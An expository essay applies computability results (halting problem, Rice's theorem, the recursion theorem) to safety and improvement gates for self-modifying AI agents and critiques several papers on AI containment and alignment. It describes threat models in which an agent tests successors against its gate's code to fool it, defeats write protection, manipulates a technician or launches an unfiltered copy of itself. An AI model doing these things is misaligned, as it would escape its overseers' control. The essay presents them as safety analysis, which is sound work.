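# Undecidability and computational limits in the design of self-modifying AI agents

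## Programs that rewrite themselves, and what "undecidable" means

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that acts on the world and can also rewrite itself, including the part that decides which rewrites to accept. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that engineers build a simple "child" program and educate it, and to I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones. A modest version is now in everyday use. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which an agent built on a language model proposes a change to its own code or instructions, and an automated check decides whether to apply it.

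Such a check is a program that examines another program and reaches a verdict. Computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that Turing helped to found, gives exact answers to questions about what such a program can find out. Some of those answers are negative, and people easily read more into them than the proofs support.

### What an agent can change

Let *p*ₜ be the agent's program at step *t*. When an input arrives, *p*ₜ uses its current code and that input to compute an action and the program *p*ₜ₊₁ that will run at the next step. If the agent doesn't change its code, *p*ₜ₊₁ is the same as *p*ₜ. Otherwise, the agent has made a *self-modification*, and *p*ₜ₊₁ is its *successor* (a word that also covers a new agent that the first one builds from scratch). Coin flips and messages from people count as inputs, so the first program and the stream of inputs determine every later version.

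The mildest self-modifications change only a program's parameters, the numbers it uses as it runs. In ordinary machine learning, for example, training adjusts a neural network's weights but not the code that multiplies and adds them. Yampolskiy gives the example of genetic algorithms, which tune software settings against a fixed measure of success. He thinks such tuning is unlikely to produce a fundamentally more capable algorithm.

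An agent can also rewrite its code, with results that range from no change in behaviour to a new method. Some computer viruses alter their own text to escape detection but still do what they did before. An optimising compiler, a program that turns source code into faster code, can process its own source. In Yampolskiy's illustration, it gains perhaps 20% in speed on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more.

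A change to the learning rule has wider effects, because the agent uses that rule to produce its later parameters and code. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for software that improves its own ability to improve, and in 2015 he knew of no working example.

Finally, an agent may be able to rewrite its *gate*, the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification. In the systems Moser and colleagues consider, the gate might be a suite of tests, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a second network that scores the first one's work). A bad change to a parameter spoils some actions, but a bad change to the gate can let in bad changes of every other kind from then on. Yampolskiy leaves open whether certain segments, such as the encoded goals and the verification module, must stay constant from one generation to the next.

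The distinctions between these kinds of change depend a good deal on how the programmer organized the program. One programmer may put in a settings file what another writes as code. The mathematics does not depend on these distinctions.

### Programs as numbers

A computer stores a program's text as a string of bits, which can be read as a whole number. So every program has a number, and a program that accepts numbers as input can accept other programs, as compilers and virus scanners do. An interpreter takes the number of a program *p* and an input *x*, and carries out *p*'s instructions on *x*. A single interpreter can run every program, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* derives this for every standard model of computation. The results below therefore do not depend on the choice of programming language.

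Logicians write φₚ for the function that program *p* computes, so φₚ(*x*) is the output of *p* on input *x*. If *p* runs forever on *x*, φₚ(*x*) has no value. Moser and colleagues use this notation for agents, representing an agent as a number *p* and a proposed self-modification as another number *q*, whether the two differ by a code patch, a reworded prompt, new weights or a new tool-use policy.

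Each function has infinitely many programs. Inserting a line that adds 5 to a variable, followed by a line that subtracts 5 again, changes a program's text and number but not its φ. A *behavioural property* is one that depends only on φₚ, not on the text of *p*. For an agent that interacts with its surroundings, φₚ can map everything the agent has observed so far to its next action, so the definition covers long-running systems as well as programs that read one input and stop.

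### The halting problem

A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if one algorithm halts with the right answer for every instance. The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem, which is whether a given program *p* eventually stops when it runs on a given input *x*.

The proof is short. Suppose that somebody supplies a program `halts(p, x)` which always returns the correct answer. Then anyone can write the following:

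```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = yes: loop forever
    else: stop
```

This program also has a number, *c*. If `halts(c, c)` returns "yes", then `contrary` loops forever when run on *c*, so the answer was wrong. If `halts(c, c)` returns "no", then `contrary` stops on *c*, so the answer was wrong again. The program `halts` therefore cannot exist. Anyone who has the code of a supposed halting checker can use the same argument to write a program and an input on which that checker fails.

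An algorithm can confirm that *p* halts on *x* by running it until it stops, but if *p* never stops, the algorithm never gives an answer. A question is *semi-decidable* when some algorithm eventually confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". The opposite question, whether *p* runs forever on *x*, is not semi-decidable, and Keller (2006) explains why in *Notes on Effective Computability*. If one algorithm could confirm every case of halting and another every case of not halting, running the two side by side until one finished would decide the halting problem, which is undecidable.

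Questions about all inputs are harder still. Keller shows that when the question is whether a program *p* halts on every input, no algorithm can confirm every "yes", and none can confirm every "no". To prove the first part, he builds from any program *p* a second program that takes a number *n*, runs *p* on *p*'s own text for *n* steps, and loops forever if *p* has stopped by then. This second program halts on every input exactly when *p* never halts on its own text. An algorithm that could confirm every "yes" could therefore also confirm every case in which a program never halts on its own text, which no algorithm can do. Many questions about an agent have the same form, since they ask whether it does something acceptable in every situation, not just in those someone has tried.

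### Rice's theorem

Halting might look like an unlucky choice of question. Henry Gordon Rice showed in the early 1950s that it is typical. His theorem applies to a property of programs that meets two conditions:

1. The property is behavioural: if two programs compute the same function, either both have it or neither does.
2. The property is non-trivial: at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

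No algorithm decides any such property for all programs.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Take a program that never halts on any input, and suppose that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, work with the opposite property instead.) By the second condition some program has the property; call it `good`. Now, to find out whether an arbitrary program *a* halts on *x*, write this:

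```
t(n):
    run a on x, and ignore the result
    return good(n)
```

If *a* halts on *x*, `t` gets past its first line and computes the same function as `good`, so it has the property by the first condition. If *a* runs forever on *x*, `t` never returns anything, and it lacks the property. Applying a checker for the property to the text of `t` would therefore determine whether *a* halts on *x*. We can construct `t` by pasting text together, without running `t` or *a*.

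The theorem covers properties such as "returns 0 on every input" and "adds two numbers correctly". It does not cover "the code is under 100 lines", which fails the first condition because adding 50 useless lines to a 60-line program makes it too long without changing the function it computes. An algorithm can decide this property by counting lines. A less obvious exception is "halts on input 0 within a thousand steps". It also fails the first condition, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds, and an algorithm can decide it by running the program for a thousand steps.

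Whether Rice's theorem applies to a property depends on how we define a program's behaviour. Keller defines it as the set of inputs the machine accepts. Under this definition, "always halts" is not a behavioural property, because two machines can accept the same set even if one rejects an input on which the other loops. If we instead define behaviour as the partial function φₚ, looping differs from rejecting, so "always halts" is behavioural and Rice's theorem applies to it directly.

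### Programs that use their own text

Arguments about self-modification often need a program that refers to itself. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, shows that such programs exist. For any computation on a program's text, there is a program that performs it on its own text. The program doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Three lines of Python illustrate this.

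```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nprint(len(me))'
me = t % t
print(len(me))
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap (the `%r`) where the template itself belongs. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, so that the variable `me` holds the program's exact text. The third line prints the length of that text. Any other instruction could replace the print instruction, as long as the template ends with the same replacement. For example, the program could pass `me` to an interpreter or a gate and then act on the result.

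A program can refer to its own code without opening the file that contains it, so denying an agent access to its source files does not rule out self-reference, at least in principle.

Moser and colleagues state the theorem in its other common form. For any algorithm *f* that takes a program and always returns a program, there is a program *e* with φₑ = φ_f(e), meaning that *e* and *f*(*e*) behave identically. This follows from the first form, which lets us write a program that obtains its own text, applies *f* to it, and runs the result on its input. That program does what its rewritten version does. So no mechanical rule for rewriting programs changes the behaviour of every program.

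### Decidable but too expensive

A question is *intractable* if it is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always halts with the right answer, but answering it for large instances needs, or probably needs, more time or memory than anyone has. The usual cause is exponential growth. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a task that takes *n* bits to specify and *X*ⁿ operations to perform is infeasible unless *n* is very small. With *X* = 2 and *n* = 100, a machine that performs a billion operations a second would need about 40 trillion years.

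Computer scientists classify decidable questions by the computing resources needed to answer them. They call an algorithm fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input ("polynomial time"). The class P contains the questions that a fast algorithm can answer, and the class NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a fast algorithm can check. One question in NP is whether some of the numbers on a given list add up to exactly a given total. Finding the right numbers may take a long time, but checking a proposed selection only requires adding them up. A question is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and every other question in NP can be translated into it by a fast algorithm. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete question would therefore give fast algorithms for all of NP. The question about the list of numbers is NP-complete.

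*PSPACE-complete* questions are the hardest in PSPACE, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They often resemble asking whether the first player in a game can win however the opponent replies to each move. PSPACE includes all of NP, so these questions are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. Whether NP-complete questions lack fast algorithms is still unknown. The conjecture that they do, written P ≠ NP, is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

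### All programs and one program

Rice's theorem rules out a *uniform guarantee*, a guarantee that one procedure works for every program in a class, when the class is all programs. Keller similarly warns his students that the halting problem is unsolvable because no single algorithm can answer for every machine, not because of any difficulty with a specific machine. For one fixed program and one fixed input, "does it halt?" is decidable in a rather empty sense, because either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

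People usually want a proof about a single program, and such a proof can exist even when no algorithm decides the property for all programs. The halting argument gives an example. Suppose a checker never gives a wrong answer but sometimes runs forever without answering, and `contrary` is built from it as before. When the checker is given `contrary` and its own number *c*, either "yes" or "no" would be wrong, so the checker runs forever without reporting a result. Because `contrary` needs that result to continue, it also runs forever. Anyone who knows that the checker never errs can therefore prove that `contrary` does not halt on *c*, even though the checker cannot report this.

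Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any fixed, trustworthy system of axioms leaves some true facts about individual programs unprovable. But a designer can choose which programs to write. She can write the program and the proof together, or she can keep to a class of programs for which the question is easy. Programs without loops or recursion, for instance, always halt, and an algorithm can recognise them by inspecting the text. Moser and colleagues make the same reservation about their own impossibility results, which do not rule out useful gates in restricted settings.

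Self-modification adds a complication. Yampolskiy points out that a proof of safety or correctness applies to particular source code, so that a rewrite calls for a new proof, though he suspects that re-proving slightly altered code may be easier than starting afresh. Sometimes, however, a single proof covers all the rewrites in advance. Here is a self-modifying program of two lines:

```
n = 10
if n = 0: stop; else: lower the number in line 1 by one and run the new program
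```

The program halts because each successor has a smaller number in its first line than the version before it, and the eleventh version has a zero there and stops. This argument holds for every version without a test run, because line 2 allows only one kind of rewrite. If line 2 instead ran whatever text arrived from outside, the successor could be any program, and determining for every possible text whether the agent ever stops would require solving the halting problem.

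## Can an algorithm tell whether an agent is safe, and will stay safe?

Whatever a self-modifying agent turns into, the people who run it want to know that it will do no harm. Rice's theorem seems to rule out a general test for this at once:

1. Safety is a behavioural property, since whether an agent does harm depends on what its program computes.
2. Safety is non-trivial, since some programs are safe and others are not.
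3. The agent may be any program.

So no algorithm decides, for every agent, whether it is safe.

The first two premises are the conditions of Rice's theorem, and the third supplies the range of programs it applies to. Several papers make this argument about AI, but they differ in how they define safety and defend the third premise.

### Harm and alignment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes the argument about superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. The paper treats the machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world *D* as input and acts on the world through its output. Two functions would together contain it. `Harm(R, D)` determines whether running *R* on *D* will harm people, and `Control(R, D)` blocks the run if it will and allows it otherwise.

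To prove that nobody can write `Harm`, they use a program whose input is a machine *T* together with an input *I* for that machine:

```
halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm_humans()
```

The first line is pure computation and harms nobody. The second line calls a procedure that harms people and then finishes, and the program reaches that line only if *T* halts on *I*. A correct `Harm` would therefore solve the halting problem.

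This proof doesn't need Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use afterwards to argue that no algorithm can recognise superintelligence either. Unlike the three premises, the proof also shows that even when everyone has read a program's code, there may be no algorithm that sorts its harmful runs from its harmless ones, because `halt_harm` is one fixed program and only its input varies. To extend this result to a superintelligent machine, they assume that the machine can simulate every program and that its language includes an operation that harms people.

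The paper defines containment strictly. A control strategy must stop every harmful run (soundness) and allow all the others (completeness). Blocking every run would be sound, and so, roughly, would total isolation, but the paper treats total isolation as giving up the machine's benefits. It acknowledges that approximate methods have made progress on other undecidable problems, and concludes that the best anyone can hope for here is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". However, the proof doesn't rule out a strategy that errs only by blocking harmless runs, which would still be sound.

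In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply the argument to alignment, which is roughly whether an AI system does what its designers intended. They expanded the preprint into a journal article, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that somebody has already worked out what people want and written it down as a *judge function* *J*(*i*, *o*), a program that returns "true" if the output *o* is acceptable for the input *i*. They also assume that every input has at least one acceptable output and that at least one input has an unacceptable one. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input.

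Suppose a verifier can determine this for any model. An adversarial model, like `contrary` in the halting argument, can run the verifier on its own code and then act so that the verdict is wrong. Melo and colleagues also derive the result directly from Rice's theorem.

Few engineers would deliberately write such a model. But one arising is more plausible with a self-modifying agent than with ordinary software, because the agent may have a copy of its gate's code and can test a successor on it before submitting the successor for approval.

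*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) draws a much broader conclusion from Gödel's and Turing's theorems, that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and hence unpredictable ways. But only questions about infinitely many cases can be undecidable, and an expressive system can still be predictable. A laptop, for example, can run any program that fits in its memory, yet it behaves quite predictably when it runs a clock.

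### Safe now, but after the rewrite?

A proof that today's program is safe does not automatically cover tomorrow's. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a single-author preprint, asks whether an algorithm can predict that safety will survive the next self-modification. (AGI is AI with the general abilities of a human mind.) He represents self-modification as a map *U* that takes the number *x* of the current program and returns the number *U*(*x*) of its successor. His theorem has these hypotheses:

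- *U* is computable and returns a successor for every program.
- *U* respects behaviour: if two programs compute the same function, so do their successors.
- The safety property is behavioural and non-trivial, and a program that never returns anything on any input lacks it.
- The successor of such a silent program also lacks it.
- At least one safe program *q* has an unsafe successor.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program *x* whether *x* keeps its status when rewritten, meaning that *x* and *U*(*x*) are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping one's status under *U*. By the second hypothesis, this property depends only on a program's behaviour, and it is non-trivial because the silent program has it and *q* does not.

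The condition on silent programs excludes one natural definition of safety, "never emits a forbidden output", because a program that emits nothing satisfies it. This is easy to fix, because Rice's theorem requires only one program whose status survives the rewrite and one whose status changes, whether or not either is silent. The condition that *U* respects behaviour restricts the theorem more seriously. Suppose an agent edits its source by replacing every 1 with a 2. The programs `return 4` and `return 3 + 1` behave identically, but the first stays as it is and the second now returns 5. The theorem does not cover this agent, or others whose edits depend on the wording of their code.

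Gumbau Mezquita then claims as a corollary that no algorithm, given a program known to be safe, can decide whether its successor will be safe. This does not follow from the theorem, and his own example is a counterexample. In that example, a program is safe if it returns an answer on every input, and *U* turns each program into one that answers on no input except possibly 0. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that is given a safe program can correctly answer "unsafe" without examining the successor. In this example, no algorithm can decide whether the *present* program is safe.

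A different example does give the result he wants. Call a program safe if it answers every input and never outputs 2. For any machine *T* and input *I*, write the following:

```
s(n):
    run T on I for n steps
    if T has stopped: return 1; else: return 0
```

This program is safe whatever *T* and *I* are. Suppose *U* rewrites every program so that it adds 1 to each of its outputs. The successor of `s` then outputs 2 for some *n* exactly when *T* halts on *I*. An algorithm that could determine in advance whether the successor is safe would solve the halting problem, even though `s` itself is known to be safe. So for some rules of self-modification, a certificate that the current version is safe does not help a general procedure predict whether the next version will be.

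### Must a certifiable agent stop changing?

Gumbau Mezquita makes the stronger claim that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing, and that such a system is no longer general. He calls this the safety–generality dichotomy.

The rule that adds 1 to each output refutes the first half of the corollary. If the starting program returns 5 on every input, its successor returns 6, the next one 7, and so on. Each version computes a function that no earlier version computed, but we can prove that none of them will ever output 2, because the outputs start at 5 and only increase. This example satisfies all of the theorem's hypotheses. The theorem shows that no single algorithm works for every starting program, but the corollary treats this as ruling out a proof about any individual sequence that keeps changing.

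The second half equates "no longer changes" with "narrow", but an interpreter computes one function that never changes, and it can run any program. Whether a self-modifying agent's behaviour has "stopped changing" also depends on whether one is describing its current version or the whole agent, since the whole agent computes a single fixed function from its observations to its actions.

The claim about unrestricted rewriting still stands, and Gumbau Mezquita states it more carefully than his title suggests. He says the theorem doesn't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe. He also grants that an agent limited to a small, fixed set of permitted rewrites may fall outside the theorem, though the limit would leave it less able to improve itself.

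### Supervisors of supervisors

A chain of AI supervisors could replace a fixed checker, with a second AI supervising the first, a third supervising the second, and so on. Research on *scalable oversight* explores similar ideas, in which people or weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, for instance by judging a debate between them. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no such chain gives an unconditional guarantee of safety. A supervisor weaker than the agent sees only part of what the agent can do, so it will miss some harmful rewrite. A supervisor able to see everything must be able to run any program, which on his account makes it a self-modifying AGI too. By the persistence theorem, no algorithm can determine whether such a supervisor will keep supervising correctly. Adding another supervisor raises the same problem for the new one, so the last supervisor in the chain always remains uncertified.

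His theorem assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, but an interpreter on a read-only disk can run any program without ever changing. Freezing one supervisor in this way ends the regress of checking whether each supervisor will stay safe. We still need to know whether the frozen program is correct, and a proof may settle that.

The argument against weak supervisors also rests on too strong an assumption, that supervisors only watch outputs on a limited set of inputs. A supervisor that reads code can sometimes cover infinitely many inputs in one inspection, for instance by checking that a program has no loops or recursion. If the agent must attach a proof of safety to each rewrite, the supervisor only has to check the proof line by line, not find it. A short program can do this for agents far more complicated than itself. Gumbau Mezquita lists this arrangement among the ways to contain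 an agent, but notes that the agent must then forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long.

He is right that every tower of supervisors ends in something that people trust without a further supervisor to check it, but people have a better chance of examining a small frozen program than an AGI.

### Does safety depend only on behaviour?

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes how Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem. He develops a formal theory of the "traits" that people might want in an intelligent machine, such as being contained or moral, and concludes that the theorem does not in general settle whether such traits are decidable. They may still be undecidable, but proving it would take a separate argument.

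Ordinary engineering also gives reasons to doubt the first premise. A braking program that computes the right command a minute too late is dangerous, although it computes the same function as one that responds in time. Similarly, a string of digits that is harmless on a screen may kill a patient if an infusion pump receives it as a dose. Strictly speaking, then, safety is a property of a program together with the machinery and people around it.

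These doubts weaken the conclusion less than they seem to. An engineer can hold the environment constant, count the time of each action as part of the output, and treat the result as behaviour again. The `halt_harm` argument doesn't rely on the premise, because it requires only that a program can do something harmful after an arbitrary computation has finished.

The second premise, that some programs are safe and some are not, also depends on the program's surroundings. On a computer with no screen, no network and no motors, no program can do harm through its outputs, so every program is safe in that respect and the property is trivial. Rice's theorem then no longer applies, and nobody needs to inspect the program. An engineer can deliberately make the property trivial without disconnecting every output.

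### Designers choose the program

The main objection concerns the third premise. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that AI developers care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Engineers have also proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system.

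Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and give train scheduling as an example. But they think a superintelligence cannot belong to such a class, because it would be written in a language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They consider this unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

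CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program step by step, and we don't usually call people unpredictable in principle for that reason.

I think CSER's conclusion would hold even if the agent did run arbitrary programs. `halt_harm` is dangerous because it harms people when the simulation of *T* ends, not because it simulates *T*. Without its second line, it would still simulate every machine, but it would be safe on every input. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a machine that can simulate anything and whose language contains a harmful operation. Their proof also requires the machine to make the harmful operation depend on the simulation ending, which a designer may be able to prevent.

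Self-modification weakens the objection, however. The designer chooses the first program, but if the agent can replace itself with any program, the agent chooses all the later ones. A gate that has to judge every proposed replacement is then in much the position that the third premise describes. The designer can still build the gate to accept only a particular kind of submission. Some programming languages already work this way. A commenter in the forum discussion *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives the example of Coq, a language for writing proofs and programs, whose automatic checks accept a program only if they can establish that it halts. Such a gate is sound but not complete, since it also rejects some programs that do halt.

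Particular programs can still be hard to understand. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with busy beavers, which are the machines that write the most symbols on a blank tape before halting, out of all machines with the same number of internal states. For each number of states, some algorithm can identify the busy beavers, but the complexity of the algorithm needed grows without limit as the number of states rises. One machine found in 2010 has only six states but writes more than 10^18,267 symbols before halting. CSER likewise expects complex AI programs to have unintended consequences, and regards this as a great potential source of risk.

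### A filter that the agent cannot rewrite

Consider an agent that may rewrite everything except one small part:

```
repeat:
    o = core(observation)
    if o is forbidden: o = "no action"
    emit o
```

The core can be any program. It can replace its own code, learning rule and goals at every step, and nothing blocks these changes. The loop and the list of forbidden outputs are stored in memory that the core can't write to. The output channel carries only what the last line emits, and "no action" is not on the list of forbidden outputs.

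This agent never emits a forbidden output, because its last line emits only what the line before it has let through. The proof doesn't depend on the core, so it holds for every core the agent could write. If a core runs forever without returning anything, the agent emits nothing, which isn't forbidden.

This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because "leads to no forbidden output" is true of every core inside the loop, and the theorem doesn't cover such trivial properties. The persistence theorem doesn't apply either, because no permitted rewrite turns an agent that has the property into one that lacks it. The agent can still carry out any computation and report the result, as long as the filter allows at least two different outputs for the core to use as 0 and 1. Generality alone therefore does not rule out a guarantee that lasts through every rewrite.

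The filter comes from Melo and colleagues. It runs a judge function on each output of a model and, if the judge rejects the output, substitutes a dummy output that the judge approves. They require the model to halt, because otherwise there may be no output to judge. If having no output is acceptable, the model needn't halt, but the judge function still must.

The example guarantees little about harm in general. It works only if a program can check each output for whatever is forbidden, and many harms can't be checked that way. A core that can express any computation in permitted symbols can also express instructions for making a poison. Two orders for chemicals may each be harmless but dangerous together, so a filter that checks one output at a time will pass both. If the output is a program that somebody will run, deciding whether it does harm raises the `halt_harm` problem again, and the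 filter must either let some harmful programs through or block some harmless ones.

The proof also assumes that the write protection works. A capable agent might find a fault in the hardware that enforces it, or persuade a technician to switch it off. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as evidence that even a system that only answers questions could manipulate the people it talks to. The agent might also get someone to start a copy of its core on another computer that has no filter. That copy would be a successor outside the loop's control. The guarantee holds as long as the outputs in the loop are the agent's only route to the world, which depends on hardware and people as much as on software.

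### Building programs from proved parts

Melo and colleagues generalise from the filter to a way of constructing programs. The designer starts with a finite set of base models that provably have the desired property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Every program built from the base models in finitely many of these operations then has the property too, so the designer does not have to decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. There are infinitely many such programs, and the steps used to build each one serve as proof that it has the property.

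The first illustration is an ordinary neural network. A single layer does a fixed number of additions and multiplications and applies a simple function to the results, so it always halts. A network made by feeding one such layer's output into another also always halts, and so does a network of any finite depth. A second illustration is a network whose output is supposed to be a probability. Training it on examples labelled 0 and 1 doesn't guarantee that its output will stay between those values, but a final step that changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1 does guarantee it.

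Each operation needs its own proof that it preserves the property. Passing the output of one program to another preserves the property "never outputs 2", because the combined program can output only what the second one can. Adding the outputs of two programs does not preserve it, since two programs that each return 1 have the sum 2.

Melo and colleagues do not spell this out, but the construction suggests letting a self-modifying agent rewrite itself only by applying operations from the list. If the first version has the property, every later version has it too, by the same reasoning that covers networks of any depth. The agent can then keep changing its behaviour indefinitely without anyone having to re-examine it after each change.

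Melo and colleagues want every program in the set to halt, and they see loops as the obstacle. A language model produces text one piece at a time and stops when it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers set a maximum length. An agent wraps the model in a further loop in which it acts, observes the result and calls the model again, and limiting the inner loop does not bound the outer one. They propose a counter for the entire system, or a hidden parameter that forces the model, after a limited number of steps, into a final state it cannot leave, whatever the input. They would like no more than about 2⁵ such final states, so that human specialists can examine each one. For the running time they suggest a limit such as 2⁸⁰ steps, which a machine performing a billion steps a second would take around 38 million years to reach.

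A third proposal is to reward the agent for the state it reaches, minus a penalty that keeps rising with time and eventually exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than a counter that the agent cannot alter, which stops the agent whatever goal it pursues. The penalty gives an agent a reason to stop only if it already pursues the goal its designers wrote down, and the alignment argument calls that into question.

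According to Melo and colleagues, alignment and other properties become decidable if the model always halts. This is correct for inputs of a fixed length of *L* bits, because an algorithm can run the model on all 2^*L* inputs and apply the judge to each output. They acknowledge that this takes too much computation to be practical; 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, give more than 10³⁰ cases. The claim is false if input length is unbounded. The program `s` above halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 is equivalent to solving the halting problem. A counter that stops the entire system after a fixed number of steps also solves this problem, because the agent can then read only a limited amount of input.

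Building from proved parts also limits what the programs can do. Suppose an algorithm can list all the programs in the set, and every one of them halts on every input. We can then write a program that, on input *n*, runs the *n*th program on the list on *n* and adds 1 to the result. This program always halts, but its output differs from the *n*th program's on input *n*, so no program in the set computes the same function. Adding it to the set doesn't remove the limit, because the same method then produces a function that no program in the larger set computes.

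Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge function. Current systems often replace it with a second model trained on examples of what people approve or reject. A proof about the whole construction can show that this trained judge accepts every output, but not that it has learned the right standard.

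## Can an algorithm tell whether a change is an improvement?

People usually let an agent rewrite itself because they want it to get better, and a gate that only keeps the agent safe does not ensure this. A gate for improvement has to compare the current program with its proposed replacement. Moser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make this comparison correctly for all programs. With a time limit, a gate can always judge a simpler measure of success correctly, but the agent may then get worse while its measured score rises.

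### The proposer, the gate and the true score

The model consists of a *proposer*, which is a program that suggests changes, and a gate *V*. Given the current program *p* and a candidate *q*, *V*(*p*, *q*) returns "accept" or "reject". The gate must halt on every pair because otherwise the agent might wait forever for an answer.

The *true score* *J*(*p*) measures how well *p* actually performs. There may be no algorithm that computes it, since an agent's success can depend on what it does over an unlimited time. A candidate *q* is an improvement if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). A gate is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement.

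To keep the proof simple, Moser and colleagues score the agent only on whether it does a single task. The score *J*(*p*) is 1 if *p* halts and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and 0 otherwise. Their Theorem 1 states that even for this score, no gate that always halts is both sound and complete.

### A candidate that is good only if rejected

Suppose that somebody supplies such a gate *V*. Let *p* be the program "print 0", whose score is 0, and write this candidate:

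```
q(n):
    me = the text of this program
    if V(p, me) = accept: return 0
    else: return 1
```

If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and scores 0, which is no better than *p*, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and scores 1, which is better than *p*, so the gate is not complete. The gate therefore cannot be both sound and complete.

The candidate's first line relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can obtain its own text. The second line works only if the gate halts. If *V* ran forever on this pair, *q* would too, so *q* would score 0 and the gate would have made no wrong decision. The argument therefore does not rule out a gate that sometimes gives no answer, like the halting checker that never errs but sometimes runs forever.

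The proof also works for many other scores, provided that the score depends only on a program's behaviour and is higher for some behaviours than for others. Suppose the score is the share of games that a chess program wins against a fixed opponent. The candidate can then play badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Moser and colleagues also extend the theorem to systems of several agents, such as a system in which one agent writes code, another reviews it and a third passes messages between them. A single program can simulate the whole system, so the same argument applies whenever replacing the proposer can change the system's score.

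### How much is new

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their tools are classical and that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Once *p* is fixed, "scores higher than *p*" is a non-trivial behavioural property of *q*, so no algorithm decides it. Their claimed contributions are the formal model of a gated update loop and the results on search, time limits and repeated updates.

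They also count it as an advantage that their proof constructs a specific candidate on which the gate fails, whereas Rice's theorem only establishes that no correct gate exists. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the usual proof of Rice's theorem, combined with `contrary`, also yields a specific program that a supposed checker gets wrong. The direct construction is still shorter, and it resembles the practical worry that a proposer that can predict the gate's verdict can write candidates to exploit it.

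### Searching instead of judging

It might be enough for a developer to find one improvement and skip the candidates that are difficult to judge. Moser and colleagues model this with a *searcher*, an algorithm that receives the current program *p* and the proposer's code. The proposer defines a list of candidates, which may be infinite, and the searcher either returns a program from this list or reports "none". The searcher is sound if every program it returns is an improvement. It is weakly complete if it never reports "none" when the list contains an improvement.

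According to Theorem 2, no searcher that always halts has both properties for every proposer. The proof constructs a self-referential proposer that lists a program *q* followed by endless copies of *p*. When *q* runs, it applies the searcher to the proposer's code, outputs 0 if the searcher picks *q*, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks *q*, it has picked a program that scores 0. If it doesn't, *q* is the only improvement on the list, so both "none" and a copy of *p* are wrong answers.

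We can show this more briefly by writing, for any candidate *q*, a proposer that always suggests *q*. With this proposer, a sound and weakly complete searcher would return *q* if it is an improvement and "none" if it isn't. The searcher would therefore give us a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

The hard part of the search is knowing when to report "none". If we know that the list contains an improvement over "print 0", the searcher can run the candidates side by side, starting new ones as it goes and giving each a few more steps in turn, and return the first that outputs 1. This always succeeds, even though no algorithm can judge every candidate on the list. But if the list contains no improvement, the search never ends.

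### Coins, secrecy and memory

Real gates often differ from the fixed, fully visible program in Theorem 1. For example, an AI reviewer may give different verdicts on the same patch, and its developers may keep its weights secret.

Suppose a gate flips coins and must give the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every pair of programs. If it flips three coins, there are eight possible sequences of results, and an ordinary program can run the gate on all eight and accept the candidate if at least half lead to acceptance. This program would always be right, so by Theorem 1 it can't exist, and neither can the random gate. Proposition 1 extends the argument to any gate that halts whatever the coins show, because the number of flips on a given pair then has an upper limit.

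The proposition applies to gates that must be reliable on every pair. It doesn't settle whether a gate can be right about most of the candidates a particular proposer suggests.

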